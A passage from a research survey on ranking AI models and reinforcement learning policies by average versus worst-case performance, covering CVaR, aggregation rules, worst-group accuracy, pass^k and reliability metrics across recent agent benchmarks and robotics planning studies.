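None of these tail-based comparisons from 2026 shows a model with a clear lead on average falling clearly behind in its worst cases. The closest example involves agents, language models that use software tools to carry out a task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested eight models on collecting trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. Each agent had to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and submit a clean set of records.

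The benchmark's original version could hardly distinguish between models, so it could not have compared them usefully at any tail fraction. Supporting software handled the retries, duplicates and submission, and the scoring program did not compare the submitted records with the correct ones. It gave a set of invented records the same mark as the correct set. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model got 96.8.

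Zhang and colleagues then made the models do the work themselves and compared their submissions with the correct records. Scores now ran from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 swapped places between the mean and the worst 20% of runs:

| Criterion (higher is better) | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
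| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.720 | 0.799 |

The tail here covers different tasks and random seeds, which determine the faults and records in each run. GPT-5 leads by only 0.006 on the mean, while Haiku leads by 0.079 in the tail. As with the two models in *SHARP*, the averages are nearly tied, so the tail result may be the only meaningful difference between these models on this benchmark.

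GPT-4o had the fifth-highest mean score but scored 0 in its worst run, while Haiku never scored below 0.787. Yet GPT-4o could drop at most one place if the models were ranked by their worst runs, because the two lowest models averaged 0 and so also scored 0 in their worst runs.

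## Combining scores across tasks, groups and repeated runs

Greater risk aversion can't reverse a ranking based on pooled pass-or-fail results, but it can reverse one based on separate pass rates for each task, group of cases or prompt. The ranking then depends on how the evaluator combines those rates.

### Four rules and three winners

Suppose three models take four tests, with up to 100 points on each:

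| Task | Model G | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 65 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 72 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 72 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 62 |

Four common rules produce three different winners:

| Rule | Good direction | Model G | Model H | Model J | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | high | 65 | 61.3 | 59 | G |
| Geometric mean | high | 56.0 | 61.2 | 55.7 | H |
| Minimum | high | 20 | 60 | 30 | H |
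| Borda count (sum of ranks) | low | 8 | 10 | 6 | J |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. For the Borda count, the evaluator ranks the models on each task and adds up the ranks. J wins this count because it comes first on three of the four tasks.

The change of winner from G to H is due to risk aversion. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both means and the minimum as members of one family. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an exponent $r$,

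$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

An exponent of $r = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and $r = -1$ gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $r$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $r$ goes to $-\infty$. Ranking models with any exponent below 1 gives the same order as ranking them by their average utility, for some increasing concave utility function such as $\sqrt{s}$ for $r = 1/2$ or $\ln s$ for the geometric mean. Lowering the exponent therefore makes the evaluator more risk-averse. G loses its lead to H at an exponent of about 0.54.

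Risk aversion does not explain why the Borda count puts J first and H last. If the four tasks are equally important, H second-order dominates J, so every risk-averse evaluator prefers H. H's lowest one, two, three and four scores add up to 60, 120, 180 and 245, while J's add up to 30, 92, 164 and 236. Like a win rate, the Borda count gives J's two-point win over H on task 4 as much credit as H's 35-point win on task 1.

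### Changes of scale

Suppose the organisers make task 1 worth 50 points instead of 100 and halve every model's score on it. The arithmetic means become 52.5 for G, 53.1 for H and 55.3 for J, which reverses the whole order without any change in risk aversion. The Borda count stays the same, because halving the scores does not change the models' order on that task. The order by geometric mean also stays the same, because halving the scores on one task multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor. H still has the highest minimum, but G and J swap places below it.

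Some benchmark designers choose the geometric mean for this reason. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it to combine the energy that language models use on seven benchmarks, so changing the number of questions in one benchmark does not change the ranking. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, divides each model's error by that of a simple baseline. With the geometric mean, the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking, as long as the ratios stay within set limits.

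For energy use and errors, though, lower numbers are better, and the geometric mean makes an evaluator *less* cautious, so a risk-averse evaluator should not use it. For example, suppose one forecaster has a tenth of the baseline's error on one task and ten times its error on another, while a second has 1.2 times the baseline's error on both. The first forecaster wins on the geometric mean (1 against 1.2) but loses badly on the arithmetic mean (5.05 against 1.2).

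### How often the rule changes the order

Researchers in natural language processing began using voting rules because their benchmarks mixed measures with different scales. In *What are the best systems?* (2022), Colombo, Noiry and colleagues wanted to use the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the separate task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. That ranking is very slow to compute for many systems, so they approximated it with the Borda count. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposed eight rules from social choice theory, including rules based on which system beats another on a majority of tasks.

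Colombo and colleagues compared the Borda count with the arithmetic mean on three language benchmarks. The Kendall correlations they report imply that the two rules disagree on about 4% of pairs of systems on GLUE, 5% on SuperGLUE and 9% on XTREME. On each benchmark, both rules ranked the same system first. The largest change near the top was on XTREME, where the third-best system by the mean was sixth by the Borda count.

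The disagreement was much greater when the rankings were built from scores for individual pieces of text. Across nine datasets, the mean and a two-stage Borda count disagreed on 24% to 50% of pairs. Some of the measures in those datasets have no upper limit, so scale may explain much of the difference. We can learn little about risk aversion from either comparison, because the Borda count is not a cautious rule.

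*ATLAS* (2026) is a better test because it compares rules that differ in caution. It measures how well 26 language models handle long documents and combines three category scores with the harmonic mean. Using the arithmetic or geometric mean instead gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, and no model moved more than three places. The rules can give very different results when a model's scores are uneven. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. Few of the 26 models can have had scores uneven enough, compared with those of similarly ranked models, for this to matter. In the energy study, where the geometric mean is the less cautious rule, its ranking also correlated highly with the arithmetic one, at 0.985 to 0.995.

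Fourati reports large drops in score but no reversal. The data are published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas of ability:

| Rule (higher is better) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every area, so no sensible rule could have ranked it lower. The figures near the bottom also depend heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were 10,000 times larger, still a small fraction of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 40.

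The arithmetic mean has a different weakness in that one task can decide the winner. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many datasets a developer must target in training to take first place. A model that trails by an average of 2 points over ten tasks needs 20 more points in total to catch up, and its developer can seek them on whichever tasks are easiest to improve. Model H needs only 15 extra points on any one task to catch G. If models are ranked by their minimum score instead, extra points on a model's strong tasks don't raise its score.

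### Worst-group accuracy

An evaluator can also divide the cases of a single task into groups, such as patients from different hospitals. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) contrasts it with average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data.

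Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can be far apart when a group is small. Waterbirds is a standard set of photographs for training and testing programs that tell land birds from water birds, and most of the birds appear against a matching background. The smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that got every image in that group wrong and 97% of the other images right would have an average accuracy of 95.9% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

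*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the criterion in terms of a changing mix of cases. If the groups could appear in any proportions after deployment, a model's highest possible average loss would be its loss in its worst group. This is the pessimistic reweighting behind CVaR, but applied to whole groups and with no cap on the weights, so a group that makes up 1% of cases can determine the ranking as easily as one that makes up 70%.

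Researchers have also used this criterion to train models. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to reduce its loss in the worst group instead of its average loss. Yang and colleagues compared it with 19 other training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. The methods improved results for neglected groups only under certain kinds of change in the data.

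They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. For example, a model that flags more X-rays as abnormal may catch more disease in the group where it used to miss cases, but it also raises more false alarms. Evaluators who focus on the worst case therefore still have to choose which errors to count.

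A guarantee that holds for every mix of groups does not cover changes within a group. In the 2025 study on spurious correlation, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably when the mix of bird species changed inside the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset.

For current language models, a benchmark of office work allows a direct comparison. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI agents 507 tasks in five lines of business, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the company's database after each attempt, and the agent passed only if every required change was there and nothing else had changed. The five models with the highest averages did as follows:

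| Model | Average pass rate | Worst line of business | Pass rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | Travel booking | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | Consulting | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | Consulting | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | Consulting | 54.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | Car insurance | 46.6% |

*Higher is better.*

Claude Opus 5 falls from first to fourth when models are ranked by their worst line of business. Among the 14 models with published results for each line of business, excluding versions the researchers trained themselves, the two rankings agree on 85 of the 91 pairs of models.

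The data don't firmly establish the reversal between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. If we treat the results as independent, Opus leads on average by 1.8 standard errors and trails in the worst line of business by 1.3. The minimum of several noisy averages also tends to be lower than the true minimum, because the lowest average is often low partly by chance. But Opus's weakness in travel booking is probably real, because GPT-5.4 scored 18 points higher there, a gap of more than three standard errors.

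### Success on every attempt

A third way to group results is to give a model the same task several times. Two measures summarise the outcome. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is pass^k. If the model solves task $i$ with probability $\theta_i$, and the attempts are independent, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1 - (1-\theta_i)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i^{\,k}$$

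With $k$ = 1, both equal the average pass rate. Suppose Agent P has an 80% chance of solving any given task, while Agent Q always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | P, all succeed | Q, all succeed | P, at least one succeeds | Q, at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 64% | 70% | 96% | 70% |
| 3 | 51% | 70% | 99% | 70% |
| 5 | 33% | 70% | almost 100% | 70% |
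| 10 | 11% | 70% | almost 100% | 70% |

*Higher is better.*

P is better on a single attempt, but Q leads on pass^k from two attempts onwards. If someone can check the results and keep the best one, P's advantage grows with every attempt.

The risk aversion in pass^k applies only to variation between attempts at the same task. An evaluator who averages over attempts and then looks at the worst 30% of tasks gets 80% for P and 0% for Q, so they prefer P more strongly than before. P's pass rates over tasks second-order dominate Q's. Pass^k favors Q because $\theta^k$ is a convex function of $\theta$. For a given average pass rate, pass^k is highest when a model solves some tasks every time and others never.

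The measure therefore suits a business that receives the same request repeatedly and needs to handle it correctly every time, but not a job made of $k$ different tasks. If those tasks are a random sample, the chance of getting all of them right is the average pass rate raised to the power $k$. For $k = 2$ this is 64% for P and 49% for Q, and P stays ahead for any larger $k$.

Evaluators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the standard estimate for a task with $c$ successes in $m$ attempts, which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

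$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Li and colleagues mainly use $(c/m)^k$, which is biased upwards but separates weak models better. For a task solved in 19 of 20 attempts, it gives a pass^20 of 0.36, while the other estimator gives 0.

### A reversal that chance does not explain

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of their 507 tasks. Another language model played the customer and varied its wording from one attempt to the next, so some of the variation comes from the customer. Technical errors counted as failures. The counts of tasks that a model solved every time avoid the choice between the two estimates:

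| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 18 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 222 |

*High numbers are good in the second and third columns, and low numbers in the last.*

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average score but second by the number of tasks it always solves. It resembles Agent Q, and GPT-5.4 is more like Agent P. GPT-5.4's average is 7 points higher than Astra's, or 2.7 standard errors if the results are independent. That gap would be convincing if the two models had been chosen in advance, but it is less convincing for a pair picked from 153. Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 in tasks always solved is almost seven standard errors.

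DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provide stronger evidence of a reversal. DeepSeek's average is 11 points higher, a gap of 4.7 standard errors, but it solves only 18 tasks on every run, compared with 70 for Opus 4.6, a gap of 5.9 standard errors. Both gaps remain significant after correcting for comparisons across all 153 pairs. None of the comparisons based on language models' worst responses showed a reversal this clear.

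Only 12 of the 153 pairs of models reverse order when ranked by the number of tasks they always solve instead of by their average score. Seven of those pairs involve Claude Opus 4.6, and three involve GPT-6 Astra.

As with P and Q, the less consistent model does better on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed every attempt at 222 tasks, so its average over its worst 44% of tasks is zero. DeepSeek solved some of its own worst 44% at least once. An evaluator worried about tasks that a model can't do at all should therefore prefer DeepSeek, which also has the higher overall average. Only an evaluator worried about getting different results from the same request has a reason to prefer Opus 4.6.

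Other recent benchmarks show large gaps between occasional and consistent success. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks, scores for solving a task in all three attempts are typically a half or a third of those for solving it at least once. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, GPT-6 Astra was again steady on one type of task, where its pass@3 and pass^3 were equal. On another type, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the best reached only 11%, so pass^3 was of little use for ranking them.

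### Reliability as a separate score

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks without known errors. They ran each agent five times on every task, then tested it with reworded instructions, broken tools and rearranged data.

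Their twelve metrics cover four aspects of an agent's behaviour:

| Aspect | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
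| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily.

Ranking the agents by reliability instead of accuracy changes their order moderately. In the combined results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.88, and 15 of the 105 pairs of agents swap places. The order changes more on GAIA alone, where the results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page give a correlation of about 0.71 and 25 swapped pairs. One agent answered 25.7% of the questions correctly but ranks fifth for reliability.

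Most of these swaps should not be read as the effect of risk aversion, because the reliability score can reward an agent for failing consistently. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At their true success rates, Agent P scores 0.36 and Agent Q scores 1, as would an agent that never solved anything. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, with 12.9% of answers correct, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the highest value in the table. Three of the four most accurate agents have the same score. Pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails gets 0 and no agent can score above its average pass rate.

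The robustness metrics also compare each agent's accuracy with its own original accuracy. An agent whose accuracy stays at 20% when its instructions are reworded scores 1, while one that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, despite being far more accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues defend separating consistency from accuracy by arguing that predictable failures are easier to manage. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its operators can find those tasks and send them to a person. That argument is reasonable for an agent that is accurate enough to use. An evaluator could set a minimum accuracy and compare consistency only among the agents that reach it.

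They left safety out of the overall average because the harm is in the tail. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average, so they recommend treating safety as a hard constraint. Yet their safety score is itself an average. It equals 1 minus the probability of a violation multiplied by the expected severity of one:

$$1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \operatorname{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

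The safety score gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a severe violation in 1%. In the combined results, two agents have the same safety score of 0.98 and both avoid violations in 96% of tasks. But the average severity of their violations is 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other.

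## Reinforcement learning experiments on average, tail and worst-case return

A reinforcement learning policy acts in episodes, such as a single game or delivery. It collects a reward at each step, and the total is called the return. Some researchers add up costs instead, so lower totals are better, and many give later steps slightly less weight than earlier ones. Most training methods try to maximize the expected return.

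Bad results can come from bad luck within an episode, an unlucky training seed, or an environment that differs from the one the policy was designed for. A ranking can reverse in the tail produced by one of these sources but hold in the other two.

### Good and bad episodes

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) compared policies on four simulated problems. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment by listing its possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state and the cost of each step. The researchers gave their program the exact probabilities, so it could calculate policies instead of learning them by trial and error.

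One of the problems is inventory control. A shop with room for 20 units restocks ten times. Each unit costs 1 to buy and sells for 3, and each unsold unit costs 1 to store until the next stage. Demand starts at around 10 and moves up or down by at most 5 from one stage to the next. The cost of an episode is 400 minus the shop's profit, so a cost above 400 means the shop lost money.

The researchers calculated one policy for the lowest mean cost and others for the lowest CVaR over the worst 20% or worst 2% of episodes. For the cautious policies they used two methods. An existing one considers only the tail, while their own also lowers the mean where it can do so without harming the tail. They then ran each policy for 20,000 episodes:

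| What the policy optimises | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 235.6 | 370.5 | 416.4 |
| Worst 20% only | 272.5 | 360.7 | – |
| Worst 20%, then mean | 250.1 | 360.3 | – |
| Worst 2% only | 286.2 | – | 386.5 |
| Worst 2%, then mean | 250.4 | – | 386.9 |

*Lower is better. Rigter and colleagues scored each cautious policy only on its own tail fraction.*

The policy that optimises the mean buys a lot of stock, which pays off unless demand collapses. It has the lowest mean cost but does worse than the cautious policies in both tails, the worst 20% and the worst 2% of episodes. In its worst 2%, the shop loses 16 on average, while a cautious shop still makes a profit of 13 or 14. Chance can't explain the reversal. Compared with the policies that optimise the tail and then the mean, the mean policy's cost is about 15 standard errors lower on average, but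 about 21 higher over the worst 20% and 46 higher over the worst 2%. The other three problems show the same reversal in both tails.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment was almost certain to produce a reversal. If one policy has the best possible mean and another has the best possible CVaR, each ranks first on its own criterion, so the order must reverse unless a single policy is best on both. The experiment is more useful for measuring the size of the trade-off. A reversal between two systems whose designers were not trying to improve tail returns would be better evidence that an evaluator choosing among existing systems needs to check the tail.

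### Policies with the same tail

The two methods in the table have almost the same CVaR but very different means. This is possible because CVaR over the worst 2% of episodes does not depend on how good the other 98% are, as long as they stay out of the tail.

An example adapted from Rigter and colleagues shows how the ties arise. A courier finds a bridge closed on 10% of trips and loses 10 minutes whatever happens next. On the other trips, the courier can choose among three routes. The steady route always loses 5 minutes. The variable route loses either 0 or 8 minutes, with equal probability. The risky route loses 20 minutes one time in ten and nothing otherwise.

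| Route when the bridge is open | Mean delay | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5.5 | 10 |
| Variable | 4.6 | 10 |
| Risky | 2.8 | 19 |

*Delays in minutes. Lower is better.*

The steady and variable routes tie on CVaR, because the delay on either is at most the 10 minutes that a closed bridge adds. The variable route has the better mean of the two, so the courier should take it. The risky route has the best mean of all but a much worse tail.

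The existing method would choose the steady route. It treats the problem as a game against an opponent who can make bad events more likely, up to the reweighting limit that defines CVaR. For the worst 10%, the opponent can make a closed bridge ten times as likely, which makes it certain and gives an open bridge zero probability in the game. The method must still choose an action for an open bridge, and it picks the one with the best worst case. This caution is unnecessary because what happens when the bridge is open can't affect the CVaR unless the delay exceeds 10 minutes.

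Rigter and colleagues proved that once an episode reaches a situation that the opponent assigns zero probability, some policy can finish it without the total cost exceeding VaR. They also proved that switching to any such policy leaves CVaR unchanged. Their algorithm tracks the cost so far, rules out every action that could push the total past VaR, and chooses the remaining action with the best mean.

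In inventory control, this cuts the mean cost of the policy for the worst 2% from 286 to 250, recovering about 71% of the average performance that the tail-only policy had given up. The benefit depends heavily on the problem. The algorithm recovers only about 7% in a route-planning problem based on Los Angeles traffic data, and nothing at the 2% level in a betting game, where the only safe policy is never to bet. It is also slower, taking about 13.5 hours for inventory control, compared with 5.5 for the tail-only method and 2.3 for the mean.

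### Planning with uncertain positions

A robot often has only a rough estimate of its position. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Standard planners average each action's penalty over the whole belief. That average may still look acceptable when there is a 10% probability that the robot is on top of a hazard.

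Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, replace this average with the average over the worst 10% of the belief at every step. They made the change in two existing planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, and ran 500 episodes in each of four environments. Caution about each step does not guarantee a good tail over whole episodes, so they also reported the CVaR of the return:

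| Environment | Base planner | Mean, standard | Mean, cautious | Worst 10%, standard | Worst 10%, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | PFT-DPW | −96.1 | −30.1 | −463.4 | −186.1 |
| LightDark | POMCPOW | −104.1 | −23.3 | −451.9 | −86.2 |
| PushPOMDP | PFT-DPW | −13.6 | −15.2 | −51.8 | −33.3 |
| PushPOMDP | POMCPOW | −12.2 | −13.9 | −44.9 | −22.4 |
| LaserTag | PFT-DPW | −13.3 | −6.3 | −67.3 | −20.3 |
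| LaserTag | POMCPOW | −1.0 | −4.3 | −83.2 | −11.5 |
| PacMan | PFT-DPW | −5.2 | −14.3 | −43.0 | −42.7 |
| PacMan | POMCPOW | −9.6 | −14.5 | −67.6 | −45.5 |

*Higher, meaning closer to zero or above it, is better.*

In LightDark, a robot crosses an area with obstacles, and hitting one carries a 10% chance of a 400-point penalty. The cautious planners do better than the standard ones on both the mean and the tail, with far fewer collisions. No planner could beat a perfect planner for the mean on that measure, but these planners have only four seconds to search before each step. Pariente and Indelman also tuned every planner's settings for tail performance, so the standard planners might have had better means if they had been tuned for the mean.

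The ranking reverses with both base planners in PushPOMDP, where a robot has to push an object past an obstacle to a goal. The standard planners have slightly better mean returns, with differences barely significant at the 5% level, while the cautious planners have much better tail returns. However, the cautious planners reach the goal in only 27% and 33% of episodes, compared with 68% and 64% for the standard ones. Someone who needs the object delivered might reject the cautious planners despite their better tail returns, because those returns measure how badly the worst episodes go, not how often the robot reaches the goal.

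LaserTag is a pursuit game in which the robot chases a moving target. Each step in a danger zone adds 10 points with 90% probability and subtracts 90 otherwise. The average is zero, so avoiding the zones doesn't raise the expected return that a standard planner maximizes. With POMCPOW, the cautious version spends 0.04 steps per episode in danger zones, compared with 4.03 for the standard version, and its tail return is much better. The standard version has a higher mean, but the difference is within the margin of error. With PFT-DPW, the cautious version is clearly better on both mean and tail return.

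Caution lowers the mean return most in PacMan, where the player has to avoid two ghosts. With PFT-DPW, the mean falls by 9 points and the tail is almost unchanged. With POMCPOW, the mean falls by 5 points and the tail improves by 22.

The cautious planner does better on both criteria in three of the eight comparisons, and the ranking reverses between the two criteria in the other five. In three of those five (the two PushPOMDP comparisons and PacMan with POMCPOW), the difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance and the gap in the tail is large. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the tail figures, each of which averages only 50 episodes.

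In Pariente and Indelman's table, an older method called iterated CVaR had the best result for the worst 10% in three of the four environments, by 0.1 to 9.6 points, although they write that their own planners had the best tail in every environment. Iterated CVaR is pessimistic about how the belief will change after each step. In PacMan, its POMCPOW version also beat the standard planner on both the average and the worst 10%, so the large loss in average return there was due to the particular risk-averse method used.

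### Good and bad training runs

Measuring the tail across training seeds takes far more computing, because each data point is a complete training run. In 2019, Chan and colleagues proposed metrics for this tail and for the tail across episodes of a finished policy. Their metrics also cover the course of training, including the worst drops from one evaluation to the next and from an earlier peak. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, a 2026 study of automated network defence, builds on these metrics.

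Chan and colleagues found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. In simulated robot control, SAC and TD3 had the best medians but were relatively unreliable after training. On Atari video games, Rainbow had a better median than IQN, but IQN did as well or better on many of the reliability metrics.

These findings do not show that the algorithms rank differently by mean and by CVaR, because Chan and colleagues divide each reliability metric by a measure of the algorithm's own performance. Suppose one algorithm has a median of 100 and averages 50 in its worst episodes, while another has a median of 40 and averages 30. After the division, the second looks more reliable, at 0.75 against 0.5, even though the first is better on both the median and the tail. The Atari data also include only five training runs per game, too few to estimate a small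 tail.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that even typical scores were unreliable. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, whereas most published comparisons used 3 to 10 runs. Some published rankings turned out to be doubtful. DER may be better than OTR, although the published medians had put OTR ahead. DER also appeared to be better than CURL, whose published scores came from the best evaluation during training instead of the last one. Small samples and different scoring rules caused these changes, not risk aversion.

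Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs. It needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision, but it discards the worst quarter of runs, so it is a poor guide for anyone worried about bad seeds. An algorithm that scores 80 in four runs out of five and 0 in the fifth has an interquartile mean of 80, the same as an algorithm that always scores 80.

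Their other recommendation, the performance profile, is more useful for this purpose. It plots the share of runs that score above each possible value. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, a 2022 paper on learning from images, notes that these curves can reveal stochastic dominance, where one algorithm's curve is at least as high as another's at every score.

The best recent data come from Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each of four algorithms 100 times on each of 48 simulated control tasks. They reported the mean return and the return of the 5th-percentile run (about the fifth worst of the 100), which is the VaR at 5%, and averaged the VaR over the tasks. All four algorithms were designed for high expected return, so none had a built-in advantage in the tail.

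| Algorithm | Mean, all of training | 5th percentile, all of training | Mean, last 100,000 steps | 5th percentile, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 28.1 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 21.1 |
| SAC | 26.8 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| TD-MPC | 39.2 | 33.7 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| TD-MPC2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 48.7 | 38.7 |

*Percentage of the maximum score. Higher is better.*

TD-MPC2, an upgraded version of TD-MPC, has the higher mean, but TD-MPC has the better 5th-percentile run, both over the whole of training and over the last 100,000 steps. By the end of training, TD-MPC2 leads by 0.6 points on average and trails by 2.9 at the 5th percentile. The paper gives no intervals for these gaps. A rough calculation from its standard deviations suggests that seed noise alone does not explain them on these 48 tasks, although a different set of tasks could easily change the small lead in the mean. As with the closest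 pairs of language models, an evaluator could reasonably treat the averages as tied and choose between the two algorithms by their tail results.

The ranking of PPO and SAC also reverses, but only over the whole of training, where PPO has the higher mean and SAC has the better 5th percentile. In the last 100,000 steps, SAC is better on both measures. The comparison is uneven because PPO trained for 10 million steps and SAC for 1 million. The later figures, which show no reversal, are the relevant ones for someone who trains a policy in a simulator and deploys only the finished version.

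The remaining four pairs keep their order on both measures and in both periods. Tanaka and Mahmood also compared Rainbow with an older algorithm, DQN, on five Atari games. Rainbow's 5th-percentile run averages 48.8, well above the 28.4 of DQN's 95th-percentile run, so an evaluator would choose Rainbow whatever their attitude to risk.

Their data also show why a standard deviation is a poor substitute for looking at the tail. About 30% of PPO's runs failed completely on a pendulum swing-up task, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean excluded those failures. Only about 32% of all the PPO and SAC results they tested were consistent with a normal distribution.

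### Changed environments

The episodes and training runs described so far all took place in the environment for which the policy was designed. In a robust Markov decision process, the evaluator instead specifies a set of plausible environments and judges each policy by its expected return in the worst one. Write $G_\pi$ for the return of policy $\pi$, $P$ for the probabilities that describe one environment, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the set. The best policy solves

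$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\;\operatorname{E}_P[G_\pi]$$

Suppose a robot may have to work on a dry or a wet floor. Policy X has an expected return of 100 on a dry floor and 40 on a wet one, and Policy Y has 80 and 70. X is better under nominal conditions, meaning the dry floor the robot was designed for, but Y is better in the worst environment. An evaluator who knows how often the floor is wet can choose by average return alone, which is higher for Y when the floor is wet more than 40% of the time.

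Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that the robust criterion accounts for uncertainty about which environment is the true one but not for luck within an episode. If Y's 70 on the wet floor comes from falling over in some episodes and doing very well in others, the criterion scores it the same as a steady 70. CVaR over episodes in a single known environment accounts for bad luck but not for the possibility that the simulator is wrong.

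The two approaches are equivalent if the set consists of every reweighting that raises no episode's probability by more than a fixed factor, because the lowest mean return over that set is CVaR, the mean return over the worst episodes. With a factor of five, CVaR covers the worst 20% of episodes. In inventory control, the policy that optimises the worst 20% and then the mean therefore does better than the policy that optimises the mean when each is evaluated on its own worst reweighting under that limit.

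Engineers who can't list the plausible environments in advance can use adversarial training. A second program chooses disturbances, such as false sensor readings or a push in the wrong direction, to lower the policy's return, and the policy learns to cope with them. Engineers limit the size of the disturbances because unlimited disturbances could make any task impossible.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of more than 60 tasks for testing such methods. It can disturb what the policy observes, the actions it takes, or the environment. The disturbances can be random noise, deliberate attacks, changes to the robot's body such as longer legs, or changes to its surroundings such as stronger wind.

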